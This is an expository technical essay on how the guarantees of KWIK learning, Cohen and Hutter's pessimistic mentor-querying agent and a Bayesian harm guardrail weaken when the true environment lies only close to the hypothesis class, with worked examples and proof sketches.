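# KWIK and pessimistic-agent guarantees when the truth is only close to the hypothesis class

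## What the guarantees promise when the truth is in the class

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they will make few or no mistakes, as long as they may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times and see the correct answer whenever they do. One framework for such proofs is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced it with reinforcement learning in mind, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing the results. Guarantees of much the same shape exist for agents that hand difficult decisions to a trusted mentor, among them the pessimistic agent, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of plausible world-models. (A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action.)

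Most of these proofs assume that the truth belongs to the learner's hypothesis class, which is the set of functions, policies or world-models that the learner considers possible. Learning theorists call such a problem *realizable*. But hypothesis classes are simplifications, and a simplified description of the weather, or of a person's judgement, will rarely match the real thing exactly. It may still come close, and then the question is how much of the guarantee remains.

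*Agnostic* often describes any problem that is not realizable, as in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015). In the narrower sense, an agnostic analysis allows the truth to lie outside the class and judges the learner against the best member of it. A problem is *misspecified*, or approximately realizable, when the truth lies outside the class but within a stated distance of some member.

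### The KWIK protocol

Before a run begins, the learner and the environment both know the hypothesis class H, an accuracy α and a failure probability δ. The environment picks a target function from H and keeps it hidden. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The environment picks an input, and it may pick the most awkward one available.
2. The learner either predicts the output or abstains, which the literature writes as ⊥.
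3. If the learner abstained, it sees the correct output, or a noisy observation of it. If it predicted, it sees nothing.

A KWIK learner has to meet two requirements. The accuracy requirement is that every prediction lies within α of the true output. One miss makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run may not exceed δ. The abstention bound is a ceiling B(α, δ) on the number of times the learner says "don't know" over the entire run, however long the run lasts. Ideally B grows only polynomially in 1/α, 1/δ and the parameters that describe the class. (Li and colleagues write ε where α stands here.)

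KWIK is demanding because an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner may not make any errors. In the older "probably approximately correct" model, the learner gets a batch of labelled inputs and then predicts on new ones, but all the inputs come from one fixed distribution. In the mistake-bound model, an adversary chooses the inputs, but the learner may make a limited number of errors and is told about each one.

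A KWIK learner may have to abstain exponentially many times on a class that a mistake-bound learner handles with a single error. Balsubramani's example is a class over n-bit strings in which each hypothesis labels exactly one string positive. A mistake-bound learner can answer "negative" by default and err at most once. A KWIK learner must be certain before it predicts, so it may need 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions to find the positive string by elimination, which is over a million for 20-bit strings.

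The guarantees assume an adversary chooses the inputs, even though most environments don't work against the learner, because an agent's actions determine what it sees next. Those actions depend on its predictions, which depend on what it saw earlier, so no fixed distribution describes its inputs. A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of inputs also holds for whichever sequence the agent brings about.

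Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small navigation task. An agent can take any of three paths, whose true costs are 12 (top), 13 (middle) and 14 (bottom). Each edge has a known vector of three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of those features with hidden weights (1, 2, 0). The agent tries the middle path and observes four edges with features (1, 1, 1), which cost 3 each, and one edge with features (1, 0, 0), which costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) fit these data perfectly. Under those weights, the other two paths would each cost 14, so an agent that trusts the fit keeps taking the middle path and never makes the observation that would correct it.

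A learner that tracks which costs the data determine does better. An edge with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the hidden weights are, because its vector is the difference of two vectors already seen. The data don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), so the learner abstains on it. The agent then provisionally assumes that cost is zero, tries the top path, and discovers that it has the lowest cost.

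### The enumeration algorithm

The simplest general KWIK learner works for any finite class with noise-free outputs. It keeps track of the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far. If all of these hypotheses give the same output for an input, the learner predicts that output. If they disagree, it abstains, sees the label, and removes every hypothesis that gave a different output from the label.

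*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) uses a class of four threshold rules, small enough to follow by hand. Rule hᵢ labels inputs up to i as + and larger ones as −.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + |
| 2 | − | + | + | + |
| 3 | − | − | + | + |
| 4 | − | − | − | + |

Suppose h₃ is the truth and the inputs 2, 3 and 4 arrive in that order. On input 2 the hypotheses disagree, so the learner abstains, sees the label + and removes h₁. The remaining hypotheses disagree on input 3, where the label + removes h₂, and again on input 4, where the label − removes h₄. After three abstentions, only h₃ is left of the four hypotheses, so the learner never abstains again.

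If input 3 had come first, its label would have removed both h₁ and h₂, and two abstentions would have been enough. The learner doesn't choose the order, so the bound has to cover the worst one. The learner never has to abstain on input 1, because all four rules agree on it and it can answer correctly without knowing which rule is true.

In general, the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. It abstains only when surviving hypotheses disagree about the label, so at least one of them is wrong and each abstention removes at least one hypothesis. After |H| − 1 abstentions, at most one hypothesis is left, so no further disagreement is possible. The true hypothesis matches every label and therefore never leaves the version space, so whenever the survivors agree, their answer is correct.

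A larger example shows how much the hypothesis class can reduce abstentions. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so enumeration abstains on at most 89 evenings and predicts the rest correctly. A learner that only memorized outcomes might have to abstain once for each of the 1,024 possible groups of patrons.

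When observations are noisy, a learner needs more of them to be certain, because one observation no longer rules anything out. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads, a KWIK learner abstains for (1/2α²) ln(2/δ) tosses and then predicts the observed frequency. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it abstains for 185 tosses, and with α = 0.01 for about 18,400. Li and colleagues build learners for whole environments by combining coin learners, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Realizability is then the assumption that each transition has a fixed probability. If that probability drifts after the learner has stopped collecting data, the learner keeps predicting the old frequency.

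### The confident error

Only the accuracy half of the enumeration argument depends on realizability, because it needs the true hypothesis to be in the version space. The counting half needs only that each disagreement eliminates at least one hypothesis, which happens whether or not any of them is right.

The definition of KWIK has the same asymmetry. Li and colleagues require the abstention bound B to hold even when the target lies outside H, and remark that "outputs need not be accurate in this case". Taken literally, this means the learner must stop abstaining after B abstentions, and its later answers may be anything.

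A class of two hypotheses is enough to show how badly the guarantees can fail when the truth is only close to the class. Suppose a caretaker sets a valve every morning and a learner has to predict the setting from the date. The two hypotheses are "always open" and "always closed". In fact, the caretaker keeps the valve closed every day except 1 January, when she opens it to flush the pipes.

On 1 January the hypotheses disagree, so the learner abstains, sees "open" and removes "always closed". Only one hypothesis remains, so the learner predicts "open" on each of the 364 remaining days and is wrong every time. The hypothesis it removed was right on all but one day of the year. The learner still kept to its abstention bound of |H| − 1, because it abstained only once.

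The number of mistakes depends on the order of the inputs. If the run starts on 2 January instead, the first label rules out "always open", and the learner makes only one mistake in the whole year, on the following 1 January.

Li and colleagues point out that an empty version space proves that the target lies outside the class. With only two possible outputs, however, the enumeration algorithm's version space can never become empty. The learner sees a label only after it abstains, and it abstains only when the surviving hypotheses disagree. If they disagree and there are only two outputs, at least one hypothesis predicts each output, so at least one remains whichever label arrives. With a third output, the version space can become empty. If the caretaker had left the valve half open on the day of the question, that label would have eliminated both hypotheses and proved that the target was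 outside the class. Even then, the learner couldn't keep abstaining indefinitely, because the abstention bound would still apply.

The requirement that learners stop asking even when they are wrong helps bound how often a combination of learners abstains. Li and colleagues describe a "union" algorithm that runs several KWIK learners side by side, each with its own class, when the truth belongs to only one of the classes. If the learners with the wrong classes could abstain without limit, the combination would have no bound on its abstentions either.

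The worked example for the union algorithm contains a confident error. One learner assumes that the output is the distance from some unknown point, and another assumes a straight line. After seeing that 2 maps to 2 and 8 maps to 4, the straight-line learner confidently predicts that 1 maps to 5/3. The union algorithm detects the error because the distance learner, whose class contains the truth, predicts the correct value, 3. The error would go undetected if the straight-line learner ran alone.

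Li and colleagues listed the unrealizable setting as an open problem in the same paper. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, called the restriction to the realizable setting a major limitation and relaxed the KWIK definition to allow for approximation error.

### From abstentions to mentor queries

The caretaker in the valve example acts as a mentor. A KWIK learner becomes an agent that defers to a mentor if the input is the agent's situation, including any relevant history, and the correct output is the action the mentor would take. The agent acts by itself when the learner makes a prediction and queries the mentor when the learner abstains. The mentor then either acts or tells the agent what to do, and the agent learns from this. Under the accuracy requirement, the agent never departs from the mentor's choice when it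 acts alone, and the abstention bound limits how often it queries the mentor.

This arrangement often motivates research on abstention. Zhang and Chaudhuri have in mind fraud detection and medical diagnosis, where a human looks more closely at the cases on which the learner abstains. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) describes a battery-powered device that can send hard cases to a large model on a server.

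The two papers differ in when the learner sees the true label, which matters a good deal for a mentored agent. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's model, the learner sees it every round, even after making a prediction, so the valve learner would have discovered its error on 2 January. In Gangrade and colleagues' model, as in the KWIK protocol, the learner sees the label only after abstaining. This seems to fit a mentored agent better, since a mentor usually isn't watching unless the agent consults them.

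Gangrade and colleagues also object to treating abstention as temporary. KWIK does so because, in a realizable and noise-free problem, one answer settles the correct output for an input. If no hypothesis in the class can handle certain inputs, the sensible policy may be to abstain on them indefinitely, so Gangrade and colleagues compare their learner with classifiers that may do so.

These examples carry over only loosely to agents with mentors. In the navigation task, the agent explored the unknown path when the learner abstained, whereas a mentored agent holds back, so the same learner can support opposite behaviour. A mentor may also vary her choice between two actions in the same situation. The agent then has to learn a probability, which takes something like the 185 queries that the coin required, for that one situation alone.

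The remaining difference is in how heavily a mistake is penalized. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats a version of KWIK in which labels arrive every round as the limiting case where the penalty is infinite for a wrong prediction and finite for an abstention. That is about right for some decisions, but for many others a small departure from what the mentor would have done is harmless, and a learner allowed a few mistakes could ask far less often.

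### Four measures of closeness

If the truth may be any function, no learner can limit both its abstentions and its mistakes. To see why, take a deterministic learner that abstains at most B times, an endless supply of different inputs, and two possible labels. The learner sees labels only when it abstains, so an adversary can work out all its predictions in advance and define the truth as the opposite label on each of those inputs. The learner is then wrong on every input except the B or fewer on which it abstained. A useful guarantee outside the class therefore needs an assumption about how far the truth is from the class, and four measures of that distance cover most of what follows.

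| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The largest gap, over all inputs, between the true function and the nearest hypothesis | The best formula for a parcel's weight is never more than 2 grams off: D = 2 |
| ℓ | The number of examples on which the truth may disagree with the nearest hypothesis | The caretaker departs from "always closed" on one day: ℓ = 1 |
| ε | The largest total variation distance per step, over all histories and actions, between the true environment and the nearest world-model | A coin lands heads with probability 0.51 and the model gives 0.50: ε = 0.01 |
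| η | The per-step likelihood-ratio gap: no outcome is more than 1 + η times as probable in truth as under the nearest world-model | The same coin, since 0.51/0.50 = 1.02: η = 0.02 |

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. D and ℓ compare functions, while ε and η compare environments in which outcomes are uncertain. Szita and Szepesvári's relaxed KWIK model assumes a known bound of the D type, while Zhang and Chaudhuri assume a bound on ℓ, which they call the "l-bias" assumption.

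A truth can be near the class by one measure and far from it by another. Suppose the class contains every constant function, and the truth is 0 everywhere except at a single input, where it is 1,000. By ℓ, the nearest hypothesis is the constant 0, which is wrong at only one input, so ℓ is 1. By D, the nearest is the constant 500, which has the smallest maximum gap from the truth but is wrong at every input, so D is 500.

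The reverse case is just as easy to build. If the class contains only whole-number constants and the truth is 0.3 everywhere, D is only 0.3, but ℓ counts every example in the run. For yes-or-no outputs coded as 1 and 0, D is almost useless, since a single exception raises it from 0 to 1. ℓ is therefore more informative for an agent that has to copy a mentor's choice between two actions.

A small η guarantees a small ε, but the converse does not hold. Suppose that no outcome is more than (1 + η) times as probable under the true distribution as under the model. The two distributions differ most on the event made up of all outcomes that are more probable under the true distribution. For each of these outcomes, the excess is at most η times the model's probability. The model's probabilities add up to at most 1, so the total variation distance is at most η.

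A small ε does not bound η. If an outcome has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it probability zero, ε can be as small as 0.000001, but η is infinite because no finite multiple of zero reaches one in a million. A Bayesian learner will give this model a probability of zero the first time the outcome occurs, however well the model has predicted everything else.

Both ε and η also take the worst case over histories, so isolated exceptions can make them large. For example, "always closed" can be written as a world-model that predicts the valve with certainty. It is right after every history except the one that leads to 1 January, where it gives probability zero to what actually happens. The caretaker is then only one exception away from the class by ℓ, but at distance 1 by ε, which is the maximum total variation distance.

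## Enlarge the class until it contains the truth

If the truth lies just outside the hypothesis class, the obvious remedy is to enlarge the class. The valve learner failed because neither "always open" nor "always closed" describes a caretaker who opens the valve once a year. Suppose the learner's class also contains "closed except on day d" for each of the 365 days. One of the 367 hypotheses is then true, and the enumeration algorithm never makes a mistake.

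With the larger class, though, the learner asks far more questions. If the run starts on 2 January, "closed except on 2 January" makes a different prediction from the other closed-valve hypotheses, so the learner abstains. On 3 January a different hypothesis is the exception, and this continues every day for 365 abstentions in a row. If the class is infinite, the bound of |H| − 1 abstentions is infinite too. A Bayesian agent can still handle an infinite class, because it weights its hypotheses by probability and can set aside improbable ones without refuting them.

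Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, enlarge the class about as far as possible. They assume only that the true environment belongs to a countable set of world-models, and suggest the set of all semicomputable ones. A world-model is semicomputable if some program can produce ever better lower estimates of the probabilities the model assigns. The set includes every environment that a computer with a source of random bits could simulate. Its members may depend on the entire history, so the agent need not assume that situations repeat or that it can recover from its mistakes. Cohen and Hutter argue that a class this large makes realizability an "innocuous" assumption.

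A short program can describe the caretaker's habit, and another can describe a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. Claiming that the truth lies outside this class means claiming that no program can approximate its probabilities, which is a much stronger claim than that some engineer's model is slightly off.

### The pessimistic agent

At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts with a positive prior weight w(ν) for every world-model ν in its class, and the weights add up to 1. After a history h of actions a, observations o and rewards r, Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight

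w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × ν(o₁r₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂r₂ | a₁o₁r₁a₂) × …

The agent keeps a second posterior, over policies the mentor might be following, and updates it only at steps where the mentor acted. It then chooses what to do as follows.

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β. This is the top-β set.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any model in the set predicts. (The value is the expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.) It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and that figure is the pessimistic value Y.
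3. It draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from the two posteriors, and computes the value X of that mentor policy in that world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, it hands the step to the mentor. Otherwise it follows the policy from step 2.

The policy in step 2 is the π that maximizes the minimum of V(π, ν) over all worlds ν in the top-β set, where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in world ν.

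Take a delivery agent that can use the usual road or a shortcut over an old bridge, with these made-up values:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of usual road | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is sound | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Bridge will collapse | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Usual road is flooded | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With β = 0.95, the top-β set holds the first two models. The worst case is 0.5 for the usual road and 0 for the shortcut, so the agent plans to take the usual road, and Y is 0.5. An agent that maximized expected reward would take the shortcut, whose average value is about 0.84, against 0.58 for the usual road. The pessimistic agent may still ask. If it draws a mentor who uses the shortcut and a world where the bridge is sound, X is 0.9, and it defers if Z is below 0.4, which has probability one in five. With β = 0.85, the set would hold only the first model, and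 the agent would drive over the bridge without asking.

### What the theorems promise

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment μ is in the class of world-models, that the mentor's true policy is in the class of mentor policies, and that the rewards that actually occur never fall below some fixed positive number. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is at least that of the mentor's policy in the limit, and the probability of a mentor query goes to 0.

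The first result compares the two policies from wherever the agent now stands. If the agent has already wrecked something that nobody can repair, the mentor would do badly from there too, and the comparison still comes out fine. Protection against such accidents comes from a third result, which they call the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let E be any event that a program can recognize from the history within certain limits of time and memory. With probability at least

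1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor does it or nobody does. The constant c_E is positive and depends on the event, so the probability goes to 1 as β does. The designers don't have to describe E, or even to have thought of it.

As a corollary, under a similar computability condition, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take. This is weaker than the KWIK accuracy requirement. For example, if a mentor tosses a fair coin between two actions and one yields more reward, the agent will eventually choose the better one more than half the time, whatever β is. Cohen and Hutter welcome this, since the agent has learned to do better than its mentor.

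### Where the proofs use realizability

Much of the work rests on one fact, that the posterior weight of the true model does not fade away. Write P for the true distribution of the data and ξ for the mixture, which is the average of all the hypotheses weighted by the prior. After data x, the posterior weight of the truth is w(P)P(x)/ξ(x). Now take the reciprocal, and average its next value over the next observation y:

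Σ P(y | x) × ξ(xy) / (w(P) P(xy)) = Σ ξ(xy) / (w(P) P(x)) = ξ(x) / (w(P) P(x)).

The sums run over y. The factor P(y | x) cancels because P(xy) equals P(x) × P(y | x), so the average equals the reciprocal's current value. By Doob's inequality, the chance that the reciprocal ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the truth starts with a weight of 0.01, its weight stays above 0.0005 forever with probability at least 95%.

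The two factors cancel only because the true distribution is one of the hypotheses. For a hypothesis that is only close to the truth, the factors differ at every step, and the argument does not rule out that these differences accumulate.

The other central step is the merging lemma. Hutter had earlier shown that each hypothesis either loses all its posterior weight in the limit or merges with the truth, meaning that its predictions about the whole future converge to the true ones in total variation distance. Cohen and Hutter use this to show that the top-β set eventually contains only models that are close to merging, so the worst case over the set is close to the real case for the agent's current policy.

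Merging is a strict standard. If a coin's true probability of heads is 0.51, a model that assigns 0.50 never merges with the truth. The long-run frequency of heads distinguishes the two with certainty, so their distance over the infinite future is 1, the maximum, even though ε is only 0.01. When the truth is outside the class, the surviving models may never merge with it.

The remaining steps lean on these two:

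| Step | What it establishes | What realizability supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights settle | Each posterior weight approaches a limit | The proof covers data drawn from the mixture, and extends to real data because the mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability |
| No weight leaks away | The limits add up to 1, even over infinitely many models | The proof compares the leftover models with the truth, and the comparison divides by w(μ) |
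| Pessimistic value leaves zero | The agent stops deferring on account of Y = 0 | Merging brings the pessimistic value close to the true one, which the assumption about rewards keeps above 0 |
| Mentor-level value | The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor | The true world-model and the mentor's true policy both keep posterior weight |
| Respect for precedent | The agent avoids causing E first | The true world-model keeps its weight, and the class also contains a modified copy of it |

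The proof of mentor-level value works by contradiction. Suppose that a pair of world-model and mentor policy keeps its posterior weight and keeps predicting clearly more value than the agent is getting. The agent would keep drawing that pair in step 3 and deferring, and from the deferrals it would learn what the mentor's actions lead to. The predicted gain could then persist only by moving ever further into the future, where discounting shrinks it to nothing. So no pair that keeps its posterior weight predicts more value than the agent gets in the limit. The true pair keeps its weight, so in the limit the agent does at least as well as the mentor. Because Z is always positive, it also follows that the query probability goes to 0.

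The modified copy in the last row, μ_E, behaves exactly like the true environment μ until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can distinguish the two, so the weight of μ_E stays at the fixed fraction c_E of the weight of μ. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is always in the top-β set. Any plan to cause E then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either prefers something else or calls the mentor.

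The safety theorem therefore requires more than realizability, because the class must contain both the truth and a twin for every event worth avoiding. Cohen and Hutter meet this requirement by using all world-models that a program can run within given limits of time and memory.

Enlarging the class may require β to be closer to 1. Since c_E is the ratio of the twins' prior weights, the product c_E × w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E, and to hold the risk to 1% the designers need 1 − β to be at most a hundredth of that weight. In a very large class, the weight may be very small. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while first, so that the posterior on μ becomes large and can serve as the new prior.

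That helps with w(μ) but not with c_E, because mentor-led data that never include E can't distinguish the twins. Suppose the prior halves with each additional bit of program length, and E takes 20 bits to describe. Then μ_E never has more than about a millionth of the weight, and a 1% risk requires a β of about 0.99999999. Designers who haven't thought of E also can't work out which β it requires.

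### Query probabilities and query counts

Unlike the KWIK abstention bound B, a guarantee that the query probability goes to 0 doesn't limit the number of queries. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the agent would make about 14 queries on average in the first million steps, but infinitely many over an unlimited run. At 1/√t, it would average about 2,000 in the first million steps. The theorem is also compatible with an agent that queries at every one of those steps and tapers off only later.

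Cohen and Hutter say they would prefer finite bounds. They know of none for agents in general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. Regret bounds are impossible in that setting because of traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo.

The closest result to a finite bound is for a related agent called Mentee. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) designed it after showing, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, that an agent which explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will, under a mild assumption, eventually be destroyed or lose the capacity to be destroyed. Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor with a probability that grows with the information it expects to gain, measured by how far the mentor's next few steps would shift its posterior.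 Otherwise it maximizes expected reward, without pessimism. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee also reaches mentor-level value with a vanishing query probability, assuming the environment is computable and the mentor's policy is in the class.

The argument is that a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. Mentee's query probability is a sum of terms, one for each combination of mentorship length and recent starting point. For the term that covers one step of mentorship starting now, the proof bounds the expected sum of its squares over the agent's lifetime by a constant times the entropy of the prior divided by the prior weight of the truth. This limits how often the term can exceed, say, 0.1. It does not limit the number of queries, because a term equal to 1/t at step t would have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum. The bound also fails when the truth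 is outside the class, because the prior weight in the denominator is then zero.

Mentee lacks the protection that pessimism adds when an agent acts on its own. Cohen and colleagues guarantee that its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but acknowledge that it might generalize badly and destroy itself while acting without the mentor. In their test, on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps, Mentee outperformed three other learning agents and its mentor, and deferred on about 7% of steps. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random, which appears to be one of the policies in Mentee's class, and Mentee's world-models covered every possible arrangement of the grid. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about what happens when the truth is outside the class.

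### The posterior that nobody can compute

The obvious objection to using the class of all semicomputable world-models is that no computer can work with it. Cohen and Hutter accept this, and say that their agent is tractable only when the class is very simple. Even the planning is infeasible if done literally, because their algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With two possible actions, two observations and two rewards at each step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ sequences.

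They reply that an idealized agent can guide practical ones, and that tractable approximations may preserve the results in practice or "perhaps even in theory". This is reasonable for planning, since a cruder search over future actions doesn't change the set of hypotheses. But a system that approximates the posterior by considering only programs below a certain length and running time is doing Bayesian inference over a smaller class, which may well not contain the real world.

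A system that trains a neural network to estimate the posterior has errors of another kind, which no hypothesis in the class describes. Either way, the large class settles the question of realizability only for an agent that nobody can build. Agents that people can build would need a theorem about classes that nearly contain the truth, and the proofs above do not provide one.

### Environments that contain other agents

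The large-class defence could fail even for the idealized agent if the environment contains a second agent that reasons over the same class. Predicting the environment then requires predicting that agent, which computes a Bayesian mixture over the class. Computing such a mixture is usually harder than computing any member of the class, so the environment may be too complex to be in the class.

Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem. A Bayesian player has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the policies that the other players follow, which is realizability applied to opponents. The difficulty is finding a reasonably large class of policies that also contains the best responses of players who reason over that class.

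Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect, to show that a class can lose its grain of truth when it is enlarged. The initial class contains, for each t, the policy "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the version that has no final round. A Bayesian player who expects such an opponent will cooperate until a defection seems close and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the Bayesian player's best response is no longer in the class.

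Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the two are equal. This exception avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

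The class of environments that programs can compute with such an oracle contains its own Bayesian mixtures, and the Bayes-optimal policies for those mixtures are computable with the same oracle. An agent with this class therefore has a grain of truth even when it faces equally powerful Bayesian agents. The long-run results about the pessimistic agent require only a countable class, which this is, so they would hold among such agents if the mentor's policy is also in the agent's class. However, Leike and colleagues prove their result for agents that maximize expected reward. A pessimistic agent's top-β set can change abruptly when two posterior weights cross, and their theorem does not show that an environment containing a second pessimistic agent is in the class.

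This solution is also further from anything we could build. A reflective oracle is limit computable but not computable, which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. Real agents are ordinary programs, so the semicomputable class contains every environment made up of them. But a real agent can only use a class it has enough computing power to handle, and an opponent with the same computing power may be too complex for that class. The problem therefore seems likely to recur at every level of computing power.

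Even a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. In matching pennies, one player wins when the two coins match and the other wins when they differ. Leike and colleagues construct two Bayesian players, one that repeats heads, heads, tails and one that always plays heads. Both priors contain the truth, but they also make each player nearly certain that any departure from its pattern leads to zero reward forever. Neither player ever adapts, although either could win every round by doing so. Players who explore by Thompson sampling, acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, do converge to near-optimal responses. But Cohen and colleagues expect Thompson sampling to end in destruction or incapacity where traps exist.

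*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops such classes for a broad range of games and uses them to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

### Later work that keeps the assumption

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if its probability of harm might be too high. The guardrail ranks theories of the world by posterior weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a certain fraction (the cutoff) of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks the action if any theory it keeps gives the action too high a probability of harm.

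They prove that if the cutoff is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest of these estimates is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the same fact about the posterior weight of the truth, and Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on a nonzero prior for the true theory. They note that when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the truth is outside the class, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. This doesn't restore the bound on harm, because the theory that best predicts the data overall may underestimate a rare danger.

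The experiment illustrates how the guarantee can reduce reward. An agent chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the episode. The 1,024 possible strings have equal prior weight, and the true one is always among them. For a 95% guarantee, the cutoff has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With a cutoff close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when the cutoff was close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. Enlarging the class makes this trade-off harsher, since the same total prior weight is split among more theories and the cutoff has to be lower.

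Bengio and colleagues list the tractability of the posterior and the effect of approximation errors among their open problems. They also suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations, which would remove the need to assume that the class contains the truth, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without a complete theory of the world.

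## Accept an error floor in proportion to the distance

A learner can also keep its small hypothesis class but guarantee less accuracy. If the best formula for a parcel's weight is sometimes 2 grams off, the learner can't be expected to predict weights to the nearest tenth of a gram, but it may still predict them to within a few grams. Its *error floor* is the error that remains however much data it sees. Ideally, this floor stays in proportion to D, the largest gap between the true function and the nearest hypothesis.

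The agnostic KWIK model takes this approach. Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient learner in this relaxed sense still leads to an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but that learning can be substantially slower than in standard KWIK, even for simple problems. Zhang and Chaudhuri describe the algorithms as methods for regression, where the outputs are numbers. D is also most informative in that setting.

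A natural relaxation requires every prediction to lie within cD + α of the true output, for some constant c. Standard KWIK is the case D = 0. For a finite class, the best possible c follows from the definitions alone.

### A finite class without noise

Suppose that the learner knows D, and that each abstention reveals the exact output. The enumeration algorithm then needs only some tolerance.

1. Keep every hypothesis that lies within D of all the outputs seen so far.
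2. For a new input, find the lowest and highest predictions among the surviving hypotheses. The difference between them is the spread.
3. If the spread is at most 2D, predict the midpoint. Otherwise abstain, look at the output, and remove every hypothesis that was more than D away from it.

Suppose a shop ships notebooks and has three formulas for a parcel's weight. Each allows 20 grams for packaging and adds 100 (A), 101 (B) or 103 grams (C) per notebook. Formula B is the closest to the truth and is never more than 2 grams off.

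| Notebooks | A | B | C | Spread | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 121 | 123 | 3 | Predicts 121.5 |
| 2 | 220 | 222 | 226 | 6 | Abstains, sees 224, removes A |
| 4 | – | 424 | 432 | 8 | Abstains, sees 425, removes C |

None of the formulas gives exactly 224, so a learner that required exact agreement would have had no hypotheses left after that weighing.

The nearest hypothesis always survives, because it is never more than D from the true output. When the spread is at most 2D, the midpoint is within D of every survivor, including the nearest hypothesis, so the midpoint's error is at most 2D, or 4 grams in the example. When the spread is more than 2D, no output can be within D of both the lowest and the highest prediction, so each abstention removes at least one hypothesis. The learner therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as in the realizable case.

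*reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar rule for a learner that consults 100 experts. If the experts who have done well agree to within a set tolerance, the learner repeats one of their predictions. Otherwise, it asks a human. Predicting the midpoint of their predictions is slightly better, because with a tolerance of 2D, a single expert could be 2D away from the nearest hypothesis, and so 3D from the truth.

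### Why no learner can beat 2D

Even a class with one hypothesis has an error floor of D. The learner can abstain only a limited number of times, so it eventually has to predict the output for some new input, where the truth may be D above or D below the hypothesis. Any prediction is at least D away from one of these two values.

Adding a second hypothesis doubles the floor. Suppose the class contains the constants 0 and 2D, and an adversary presents a new input in every round. Whenever the learner abstains, the adversary reveals the output D, which is within D of both hypotheses, so no finite number of abstentions shows the learner which one is nearest. A deterministic learner must predict at some point, and the adversary can work out in advance when that will be. The true output at that point could be −D if 0 is the nearest hypothesis, or 3D if 2D is. These values are 4D apart, so any prediction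 misses one of them by at least 2D.

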